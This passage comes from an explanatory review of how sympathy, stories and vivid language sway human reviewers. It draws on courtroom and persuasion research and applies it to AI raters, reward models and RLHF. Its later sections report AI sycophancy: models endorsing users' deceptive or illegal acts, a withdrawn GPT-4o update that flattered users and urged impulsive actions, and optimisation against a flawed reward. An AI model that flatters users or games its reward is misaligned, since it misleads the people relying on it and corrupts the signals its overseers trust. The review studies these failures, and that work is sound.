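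American judges may respond more to sympathy than judges elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the first result may have been partly luck, since small experiments tend to attract attention when they happen to produce large effects. The larger experiment again found that the earlier ruling had little influence, with gaps of five or six points that could easily be due to chance. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), the published version, describes that ruling as horizontal precedent, meaning that it came from the same court. Judges might well give more weight to a ruling from a higher court that could overturn their decisions.

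Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. They found no evidence that legally irrelevant sympathies affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Sixty-one judges are too few to rule out a modest sympathy effect, but for one carefully documented case, nine points or less seems a better working guess than 45.

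### Gruesome photographs

Jurors lack a judge's training, and sympathy does seem to influence real juries. Wistrich and colleagues cite a classic study of American juries in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel attributed roughly 20% of disagreements between judge and jury in criminal cases to the jury's sympathies. The share of all trials was much smaller, since that figure covers only the cases where judge and jury disagreed.

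Most experiments on upsetting evidence use photographs. The slight rise in guilty verdicts mentioned earlier comes from a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues, a statistical summary of separate studies. Van Doorn and colleagues report that this rise was larger when the comparison group had seen no pictures than when it had seen neutral ones.

An Australian experiment by David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty (2006) shows why the choice of comparison matters. They gave 102 mock jurors a murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. About 9% convicted without photographs, 38% with neutral ones and 41% with gruesome ones. Neutral photographs raised the conviction rate by 29 points, and the rate with gruesome ones was only three points higher, a difference of about one juror. Comparing only the gruesome photographs with no photographs would therefore make gore seem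 responsible for the whole 32-point rise.

People may treat any photograph as a sign that the prosecution has solid proof, even if it doesn't help show who committed the crime. The gruesome pictures made jurors angrier with the defendant, and the angrier jurors gave more weight to the prosecution's evidence. Gruesome written descriptions had no effect on verdicts.

Research on why photographs have this effect is limited. Most of the studies that van Doorn and colleagues reviewed used convenient volunteers, such as students. In one study, participants didn't find the evidence meant to be gruesome particularly so, which makes its null result weak evidence about the effect of gore. Van Doorn and colleagues also describe a theory by the psychologist Mark Alicke and co-workers, which predicts that emotion has little influence when the evidence of guilt is very strong and more when it is ambiguous.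 This agrees with Wistrich and colleagues' view that feelings matter most on close legal questions.

### Victim impact statements

A victim impact statement describes the harm a crime did to the victim or their family, usually when a court is choosing a sentence. The US Supreme Court allowed such evidence in death penalty cases in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), reversing its rule from four years earlier. These statements are harder to assess than photographs because the extent of the harm can legitimately affect the sentence. A harsher sentence after a moving statement may reflect the grief in the speaker's voice or new facts about what the family lost.

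Experiments and studies of real trials have found different effects. Ray Paternoster and Jerome Deise (2011) showed people a video of the sentencing stage of a death penalty trial, with or without victim impact evidence, and those who saw the evidence were more likely to choose a death sentence. Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells (2003) interviewed people who had served on death penalty juries in South Carolina and found no significant link between such evidence and the sentence. The experiment is better evidence of cause because it randomly assigned people to see the victim impact evidence or not. In real trials, prosecutors decide when to use such evidence, and jurors have often already heard so much about the killing that it may add little.

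Which emotion a statement arouses may matter too. Van Doorn and colleagues cite a study in which people watched the sentencing stage of a murder trial and became both angrier and sadder. Only the increase in anger made a death sentence more likely. A family's quiet grief might therefore affect a sentence less than a speech that blames the defendant, even if both make listeners cry.

In May 2025, an Arizona court heard a statement from an AI-generated likeness of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting in 2021. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the statement, which included a message of forgiveness to Gabriel Horcasitas, the man who shot him. His family made the video, which recreated his face and voice. Judge Todd Lang praised it and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested. The defence gave notice of an appeal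 soon afterwards.

The extra year doesn't show that the video lengthened the sentence. Pelkey's family had asked in their own names for the maximum sentence, the judge had heard other statements, and nobody knows what he would have done without the video. A fair test would compare the video with Wales reading the same script herself. Because the words would be the same, any difference would come from Pelkey's apparent presence. Research cited by Wistrich and colleagues gives some reason to expect a difference, since people who watched video of a trial reacted more emotionally than those who read the transcript. But the video's message was forgiveness, so a judge moved by it might have become more lenient.

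### When suffering counts against the victim

Suffering does not always attract sympathy. Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons (1966) had students watch a woman who appeared to be receiving painful electric shocks in a learning experiment. Students who could vote to have her rewarded instead of shocked thought fairly well of her. Those who expected her suffering to continue rated her less favourably, and those who believed she had agreed to suffer for their sake rated her lowest. Lerner and Simmons argued that people want to believe the world is just, and that when they can't help an innocent victim, they can protect that belief by thinking less of the victim.

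The students rated a person's character and gave no verdict, so the experiment doesn't show that jurors acquit defendants whose victims suffer most. It does suggest that powerlessness may change how people react to suffering. A reviewer who reads a distressing conversation and can't help the user might start to find the user foolish or annoying, and then judge the chatbot's harmful reply less severely. A manager who tests only for excessive sympathy would miss this effect.

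### What carries over to reviewers of AI

The percentages themselves do not carry over to reviewers of AI. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2025) concludes that lay people usually behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks, and that only quite realistic experiments with real judges are likely to predict what judges do in court. The same caution applies to using an experiment on students to predict how a release panel will behave, or one on judges to predict how raters will. Law students and federal judges responded in opposite ways to the same appeal, and they have more in common with each other than either group has with a contractor rating chatbot answers.

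The effect of sympathy also depends on how many cases are close calls. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, quoted by Wistrich and colleagues, guessed that at least nine-tenths of court cases have only one possible outcome. If sympathy shifted verdicts by 16 percentage points in the remaining tenth and had no effect elsewhere, it would change fewer than two verdicts per hundred overall. A rater comparing two fairly good answers may face close calls much more often, so an equally strong influence could change more of that rater's verdicts. A reviewer checking a dose against a written limit would face very few close calls.

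In court, the verdict helps or hurts the person who arouses sympathy, but a reviewer's verdict on an AI may not. The grieving daughter in the paracetamol example gains nothing if a reviewer approves the answer, so concern for her gives the reviewer less reason to bend the rule. The courtroom comparison is closer when the verdict affects someone the reviewer can picture, such as a lonely user who would lose a companion chatbot, or the chatbot itself if it pleads to stay on.

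Judges also work under conditions that most reviewers of AI lack. They hear from both sides, give reasons and know that a higher court may correct them. A rater usually sees an answer without anyone arguing against it. But raters see so many answers that they may grow used to emotional appeals, just as Wistrich and colleagues think judges may grow used to apologies. Release panels differ from both because their members talk to one another. Van Doorn and colleagues call for more research on the effect of such discussion, and Wistrich and colleagues say it is unclear whether groups resist emotion better than individuals do.

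The finding about written reasons is probably the one that best applies to reviewers of AI, because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Federal judges' decisions differed sharply depending on the defendant's character, but their written reasons never mentioned it. An auditor who reads reviewers' explanations one at a time could therefore find each one sensible and still miss the influence, which would appear only in a comparison of verdicts on the two versions of a case.

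## Estimating the effect from stories and vivid language

Judges are hard to recruit, so the courtroom estimates come from a few small experiments. Persuasion researchers have run many more experiments on stories, and *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) examines 17 meta-analyses of them. These experiments usually measure how much people come to agree with a message, such as advice to go for cancer screening, whereas a reviewer of AI has to judge whether the message is any good. Two recent experiments are closer to a reviewer's job, one on spotting faulty arguments and one on deciding when to trust an AI's prediction. Their participants were volunteers rather than working reviewers, but they judged text that language models had written or altered.

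### The same content with and without a story

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 77 experiments on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, with 24,380 participants. People who received a story ended up 0.24 standard deviations closer to its message than people who received no message or an unrelated one. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who received the story would agree more with the message about 57% of the time.

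This figure overstates the effect of the storytelling itself, because the story group also received information that the other group lacked. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with the same information. In these, stories had a larger effect by 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so the true advantage could be zero or quite large.

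*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) gives a more precise estimate from 14 experiments, some of them with printed stories. Stories persuaded people more than non-narrative messages did, by 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards and by 0.16 at follow-up, about two months later on average. The immediate advantage was 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but only 0.02 for beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues also found almost no advantage for beliefs (0.01), though with a wide margin of error.

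An effect of 0.14 would change few verdicts. Suppose reviewers' approval of an answer follows a bell curve, and they pass it if their approval is high enough. An answer that 10% of reviewers would have passed would now be passed by about 13%, and one that half would have passed would be passed by about 56%. For the daughter's story to produce the jump from 10% to 25% in the invented tablet example, its effect would have to be about four times as large.

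The result for beliefs is mildly reassuring for reviewers of factual accuracy. Whether twelve tablets is a safe dose is a matter of belief, while "overall helpfulness" is closer to an attitude, so a story may affect a helpfulness score more than an accuracy score. However, most of the experiments Oschatz and Marker pooled were about health, where campaigners generally use stories to promote sound advice. These experiments don't show how much a story helps persuade people of a false claim.

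These experiments also give only weak support to the idea that stories persuade by absorbing people. Oschatz and Marker estimated that this absorption, called transportation, accounted for about 0.01 of the immediate effect and none they could detect later. They had too few studies to measure this well, so absorption could matter more than they estimated.

Stories had an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories and 0.11 in the field, where the interval included zero. Raters are more like the laboratory participants because they are paid to read to the end, although a tired rater may skim. Rahmani and colleagues note that the effect nearly always fades when researchers follow the same people over time, but they found similar averages for immediate and delayed measurements. A moving case in a rater's training materials could therefore still have some influence weeks later.

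### Why the average is a poor guide to the next case

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) compared 30 ways of varying a message, using 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. Telling a story instead of giving a non-narrative message had an average correlation of 0.067 with persuasion. Doubling a correlation this small gives the approximate effect in standard deviations, here 0.13, which is very close to Oschatz and Marker's figure. The average correlation was 0.19 for giving strong arguments instead of weak ones and 0.225 for giving more evidence, each about three times the correlation for stories.

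O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, which give the plausible range for the effect in the next single study rather than for the average effect, as a confidence interval does. The prediction interval for stories ran from about −0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, so the next story could easily backfire. Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included both positive and negative values.

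O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether the effect becomes predictable once we specify the audience or the kind of message. Across 214 combinations of two such conditions, 211 of the intervals still included effects in both directions. A review manager therefore can't look up the right figure for a case such as contractors reading sad medical anecdotes, and will learn more from testing their own reviewers with their own matched pairs.

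### Stories against statistics

A release panel often has to choose between a story, such as a transcript of one bad incident, and statistics, such as a table of failure rates. In the 16 experiments that O'Keefe and Hoeken analysed, statistics were slightly more persuasive than narrative evidence, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The overall figure may combine opposite effects on different outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis aimed at health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories increased perceived risk and the intention to act, and that video strengthened their effect on perceived risk.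 The influence of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances.

The evidence on attitudes is mixed. Stories changed attitudes more than non-narrative messages in general, but less than statistics specifically. The finding about intentions is more consistent. If it applies to release panels, a member who has read the transcript might estimate the same failure rate as a colleague who has read only the table, yet be much keener to delay the launch. A manager who checked only whether members understood the numbers would miss this difference.

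### The dispute over vividness

Psychologists have argued for more than forty years about whether vivid writing is more persuasive than plain writing. Blondé and Girandola (2016) recount the dispute in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and called the effect "weak if existent at all". Later experiments by Rebecca Collins, Taylor and others suggested that the effect was partly an illusion. People rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages changed their attitudes no more than plain ones did.

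Vividness can make a message less persuasive. In an experiment with 171 students, Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found that participants agreed less with a concrete version of an editorial than with an abstract one, by 0.46 standard deviations. They suggested that vivid details distract people from the main point. A reviewer distracted in this way might miss a good argument as easily as a bad one.

One proposed explanation for these mixed results is the availability-valence hypothesis, from *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986). It holds that vivid material brings more associations to mind, which help or hurt the message depending on whether they are favourable. Blondé and Girandola found some support for this, since vividness improved attitudes more in studies where people reported more positive thoughts, but only six studies had the necessary data.

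Smith and Shaffer (2000) describe another view, that vividness matters only when several things compete for a person's attention. On this view, many laboratory tests found no effect because participants had nothing else to attend to. If it is right, those tests underestimate the risk for a rater who has two long answers on the screen and a queue of other items to review.

Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages had a larger effect than pallid ones, by 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. Without the outliers, these differences fell to 0.17 and 0.22. The largest effect was 2.22, from a study of 118 internet users, which is unlikely to be typical. Small studies with large effects also seemed over-represented, though a formal test for this fell just short of significance. Blondé and Girandola concluded that publication bias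 was unlikely, which seems optimistic. About 0.2 is a safer working figure than 0.3 or 0.4.

"Vivid" also meant quite different things across the experiments, including photographs, concrete words and personal testimony. Testimony seemed to have the strongest effect on intentions, but that estimate comes from only five experiments, one of which is the outlier of 2.22. Across 15 studies, O'Keefe and Hoeken found that intense wording by itself changed persuasion by about 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

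### One identifiable victim

The identifiable victim effect is a tendency to do more for one particular person than for people described only as a group or a number. It would matter in AI review if reviewers judged the same incident more harshly when the report named the user and described her life than when it said only "a user".

O'Keefe and Hoeken analysed 41 experiments with 15,967 participants and found a small average correlation of 0.052, equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. The confidence interval only just excluded zero, so modest publication bias could account for the whole effect. The prediction interval included both positive and negative effects.

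Some versions may have a larger effect. In ten American experiments that included a picture of the victim, the correlation was 0.116. But those experiments had only 737 participants in total, and they were one of 107 subsets that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined for this effect alone, some of which were bound to show a larger correlation by chance. Removing names and photographs from incident reports is easy and protects privacy, but there is little reason to expect it to change many verdicts.

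### Bad arguments with added emotion

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) asked readers to find faults in arguments, which most of the experiments so far did not require. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational material, 40 for each of five fallacies, such as attacking the person or treating popularity as proof. Four language models then wrote 800 emotional versions. In one example, the original argument is that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The emotional version adds a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around a room.

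The models added a personal story, added a mental picture as in the ferret example, or put emotionally loaded words into the argument itself. Chen and colleagues had also tried more general "vivid language", but dropped it because it often changed the reasoning. For each argument, three college-educated native English speakers chose one of the five fallacies or "none", named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

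Readers were worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional arguments than in the originals. Their F1 score fell from 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when readers miss a fallacy or name it where it doesn't apply. Convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Loaded words produced the lowest score for three of the four models, and Chen and colleagues single them out as the most harmful method. On average, though, stories did just as much damage (0.468, against 0.473 for loaded words), and mental pictures did less (0.505). Readers rated arguments with loaded words slightly less convincing than the originals, but still got worse at saying what was wrong with them.

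A reader can reject an argument without finding its flaw, because the conclusion is plainly silly or the tone is irritating. Emotional words can also draw attention away from the step between premise and conclusion, where the flaw is. A reader who overlooks that step doesn't feel persuaded, because missing a flaw feels the same as there being no flaw. Asking reviewers whether an answer swayed them is therefore a poor check. Collins and her colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which people thought vivid messages were persuasive when they weren't.

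The rating scale may also have failed to register some persuasion. Readers gave 59% of arguments the lowest score, 1, and a reader whose opinion of an argument rose from "hopeless" to "very weak" would still have given it a 1.

The emotional versions mainly made readers worse at identifying why an argument was fallacious. Readers still labelled 86% of them as fallacious, compared with about 91% of the originals. That five-point drop is the relevant figure for a rater who only passes or fails an answer. The drop in F1 matters more for a red-teamer or transcript judge, because developers may try to fix the wrong fault if the report names the wrong one.

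Reader error may not explain all of the 14.5% drop. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of rewrites from eight models and found that 89% kept the original fallacy. In the rest, a reader who correctly named the new flaw would have been marked wrong. The four models in the main experiment were chosen partly because they preserved the reasoning well, so this problem was probably smaller there, but it could still explain part of the drop. The main text gives no significance test for the drop.

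A bigger limitation is that every argument in the test was fallacious. Suppose readers had also judged sound arguments and wrongly called 20% of the unemotional ones fallacious. If that rate were 12% for the emotional ones, emotion would mostly have made readers more lenient. If it were 20% or higher, emotion would have made them worse at telling sound arguments from fallacious ones. The fall from 91% to 86% is consistent with either explanation. The difference matters because a stricter pass mark can correct leniency but can't restore readers' ability to tell the arguments apart.

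The readers' own feelings are further, though weaker, evidence. F1 was 0.283 when readers reported fear, 0.337 for sadness, 0.437 for no particular emotion and 0.528 for enjoyment. The difference between fear and no emotion was statistically significant, and the difference between sadness and no emotion narrowly missed significance. The low score for sadness does not necessarily contradict the evidence that sad people attend more to detail, because that evidence concerns moods people already had, not sadness about the item itself. The feelings were also not randomly assigned, so the score for fear may be low simply because frightening arguments contain fallacies that are harder to name.

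Readers found arguments more convincing when they felt enjoyment, fear or sadness than when they felt nothing, even though they were best at naming fallacies when they felt enjoyment. A reviewer who enjoys an answer might therefore spot its flaw and still score it too highly.

### Explanations for an AI's prediction

Reviewers increasingly see an AI's verdict, often with a written explanation, when they give their own. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether these explanations help. Their 320 participants used a table of facts to judge either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone also saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read an explanation in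 a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

"Narrative" here means an explanation in ordinary prose, with or without characters or a plot, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasive wording than about absorption in a story. Each participant made 20 decisions and was told after each one whether it was correct, feedback that most raters never get.

Marusich and colleagues had registered three predictions before collecting the data. They expected more persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, to make people follow the AI more often, and to weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. The results were mostly negative:

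- **Accuracy** did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = 0.44).
- **Reliance**, the share of decisions in which people followed the AI, did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the predicted order. It was clearly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and reliance tapered off with the extreme style.
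- **Confidence** tracked accuracy about equally well whatever explanation people read.

Giving any reasons seemed to matter more than embellishing them. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, and participants may have found them hard to believe.

An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests how people can follow a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. Reliance rose at least as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow it 3 percentage points more often when it is right and 7 points more often when it is wrong. They gain 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points of accuracy and lose 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, so their overall accuracy stays the same, but they catch fewer of the AI's errors.

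That would be a bad trade for a reviewer, who is usually there to catch errors. But this finding is exploratory, as are the next two, and all three need a planned test before anyone relies on them. People took longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, even though the timer started only once the full text had appeared. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with either persuasive style (18 and 19 out of 80) than with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation (24 and 25), but these differences were not statistically significant.

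All the explanations supported the model's actual prediction. Marusich and colleagues did not test explanations designed to deceive, so their null result for accuracy is not evidence that reviewers could resist such explanations.

### Effects by type of content

In this table, SD means standard deviations, and correlations have been doubled to put them on roughly the same scale.

| Content and comparison | Outcome | Effect | Strength of evidence |
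|---|---|---|---|
| Story against no message or an unrelated one | Agreement with the message | 0.24 SD | Strong: 63 comparisons, but the story also adds information (Rahmani and colleagues) |
| Story against a non-narrative message | Attitudes and intentions | 0.16–0.17 SD immediately | Moderate: 14 experiments, mostly on health (Oschatz and Marker) |
| Story against a non-narrative message | Beliefs | 0.02 SD immediately | Moderate: five experiments, no detectable difference (Oschatz and Marker) |
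| Statistics against narrative evidence | Persuasion | 0.09 SD in favour of statistics | Weak: could be chance (O'Keefe and Hoeken) |
| Vivid against pallid message | Attitudes | 0.31 SD, or 0.17 without outliers | Disputed: many small studies and mixed methods (Blondé and Girandola) |
| Intense against mild language | Persuasion | 0.04 SD | Moderate: 15 studies, no detectable effect (O'Keefe and Hoeken) |
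| Identifiable against unidentified victim | Persuasion | 0.10 SD | Weak: 41 studies, but the interval barely excludes zero (O'Keefe and Hoeken) |
| Emotion added to fallacious arguments | Naming the fallacy | F1 down 14.5% | Suggestive: one experiment with no sound arguments (Chen and colleagues) |
| Emotion added to fallacious arguments | Convincingness | Up 0.04 SD | Suggestive: same experiment, with most ratings at the bottom of the scale (Chen and colleagues) |
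| Explanation added to an AI prediction | Accuracy of decisions | No detectable change | Moderate: one preregistered experiment (Marusich and colleagues) |
| Explanation added to an AI prediction | Following the AI | Up, most clearly with neutral wording | Moderate: same preregistered experiment (Marusich and colleagues) |
| Explanation added to an AI prediction | Following the AI when it is wrong | Up | Weak: exploratory analysis only (Marusich and colleagues) |

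## Rating outputs for training

Most effects that persuasion researchers have measured would change only a few verdicts in a hundred. That might not matter much in a release meeting, but it matters more when reviewers rate outputs for training, because a bias that changes the result of a few comparisons per hundred can end up affecting most of a chatbot's answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

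The reward model has to work backwards from many preference labels to a score for each answer. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. During training, the developers adjust the rewards until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

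Suppose raters compare two answers to the paracetamol question. One states the limit accurately in flat prose, and the other is warm but less accurate. If the warmth had no effect, the accurate answer would lead by 0.5 and win 62% of comparisons. Now suppose that half the raters add 0.8 to the warm answer because it moves them. Among these raters, the accurate answer trails by 0.3 and wins only 43% of comparisons. When the developers pool all the labels, the accurate answer wins about 52%, which corresponds to a lead of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1. The accurate answer still wins most comparisons, but it has lost four-fifths of its lead even though half the raters were unmoved. If all the raters add 0.8, the warm answer wins about 57% of comparisons.

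Collecting more labels makes the measured share more precise but doesn't remove the effect of warmth. With 1,000 labels, the share would typically fall within 1.6 percentage points of 52.4%, and with 100,000, within 0.16 points. The 52.4% figure is wrong only if the criterion excludes warmth.

### How optimisation enlarges a small error

When developers train the chatbot on these rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. For an idealised version of this training, the result has a simple form:

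new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ)

λ is the strength of the penalty. For any two answers, training multiplies the odds of one against the other by e^(lead/λ). If the starting model writes the two paracetamol answers equally often and λ is 1, the chatbot will give each about as often as the raters preferred it. With a weaker penalty, it goes much further than the raters did. The last column of this table uses a λ of 0.1.

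| Raters who add 0.8 for warmth | Comparisons the accurate answer wins | Its learned lead | Its share of the chatbot's answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.5 | 99% |
| Half | 52% | 0.1 | 72% |
| All | 43% | −0.3 | 5% |

In the last row, raters prefer the warm answer 57% of the time, and the chatbot gives it 95% of the time. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because in real training the chatbot chooses among countless possible answers and training stops before reaching the optimum.

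Training a model further on a flawed reward can also make the model worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite experiments by Leo Gao and co-workers. They used a large "gold" reward model as the standard and trained against an imperfect copy of it. The copy's score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

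Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training increases an unwanted behaviour. In their idealised model, the behaviour becomes more common if the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average exponential weight, e^(r/λ), than the answers that don't. Training therefore has little to amplify if the starting model almost never behaves that way. A reward model can also prefer accurate answers on average and still increase the behaviour, because the exponential gives the highest scores far more weight. Under strong optimisation, a few very charming wrong answers with top scores can outweigh many right answers that score slightly better than typical wrong ones, and a developer who checks only average rewards could miss them.

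### Sycophancy

Researchers have studied this process most closely in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In 2022, Ethan Perez and co-workers documented sycophancy using tests written by language models and found that it tended to increase with model size. Mrinank Sharma and co-workers then found it in several commercial assistants and looked for a cause in existing preference data. Shapira and colleagues report that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

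That is fairly direct evidence that preference labels reward agreement, but it doesn't show that the raters felt anything. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour the answer that seems more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, which would be an emotional influence. But a rater who shares the user's misconception will also prefer the answer that repeats it, simply because they don't know it's wrong. The researchers conjecture, but haven't tested, that this second bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

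Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others.

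On most questions, the reward models favoured truthful answers. Raters' feelings may not explain all the exceptions, since a reward model that can't identify the right answer can't reliably reward a correction.

People who use chatbots also seem to like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. According to United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, participants still rated the sycophantic model higher in quality and trusted it more. They rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective,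 so telling people to discount flattery might not help much if they don't notice it.

### Accuracy against approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared how a chatbot performs in tests with how much people like it. They created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, two sycophantic versions were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the plain version had no extra instructions. All four scored 53–54% on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the plain version 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

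Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and the plain version 4.41, and they also trusted the plain version more.

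These results do not show that participants preferred falsehoods, because the policy questions had no correct answer and the accuracy scores came from a separate test. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone rather than the disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both problems. Whatever the participants' reasons, a developer who trains on such ratings would still penalize the version that best withstands pressure.

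However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the plain version, which already agreed with users often. The study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. If the result holds more widely, user ratings may push a blunt model towards agreement more strongly than they push an agreeable one towards flattery. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions, including the objective one.

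### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

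Users who click thumbs-up have usually written the prompt too, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most agreement. The OpenAI case fits their conjecture but can't confirm it, because OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

The decision to release the update was also a human review, and feelings influenced it. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it. The other tests generally looked good. OpenAI went with the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

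The testers were uneasy because of a real fault that the tests had missed, so this case supports recording such reactions even when people can't explain them. It provides little evidence of how reliable the reactions are, because people are more likely to notice earlier warnings after a launch fails, and testers may have felt just as uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

### Does warmth itself make models less accurate?

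Raters who reward warmth might reduce accuracy even if they never prefer a wrong answer. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and a language model trained on their writing may have learned to associate warmth with reluctance to contradict. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this idea in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations with people to be warmer, while trying to preserve the content, and trained five models on the result.

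The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of test questions. Their error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these task averages.) The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

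The models learned by imitating example replies, without raters. The experiment therefore shows what else might change when a model becomes warmer, but it didn't test whether training on preference labels would have the same effect.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that a warm tone makes models less reliable. They argue that training a model on casual conversation may make it worse at exam-style questions whatever the tone. They prepared three versions of 15,870 conversations, with the original replies, warm replies, or replies whose tone was adapted to the subject. They then trained three models, each with about eight billion parameters, on each version.

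The original replies also lowered one model's score on a truthfulness test from 74% to 65%, the same drop the warm replies caused. Four of the tests covered truthfulness, honesty, trivia and medical knowledge, much like those Ibrahim and colleagues used. Across the three models, these four tests gave twelve comparisons between warm and original replies. Warm replies led to a better score in seven, a worse score in four and a tie in one. Warmth therefore can't be the main cause of the decline in these small models.

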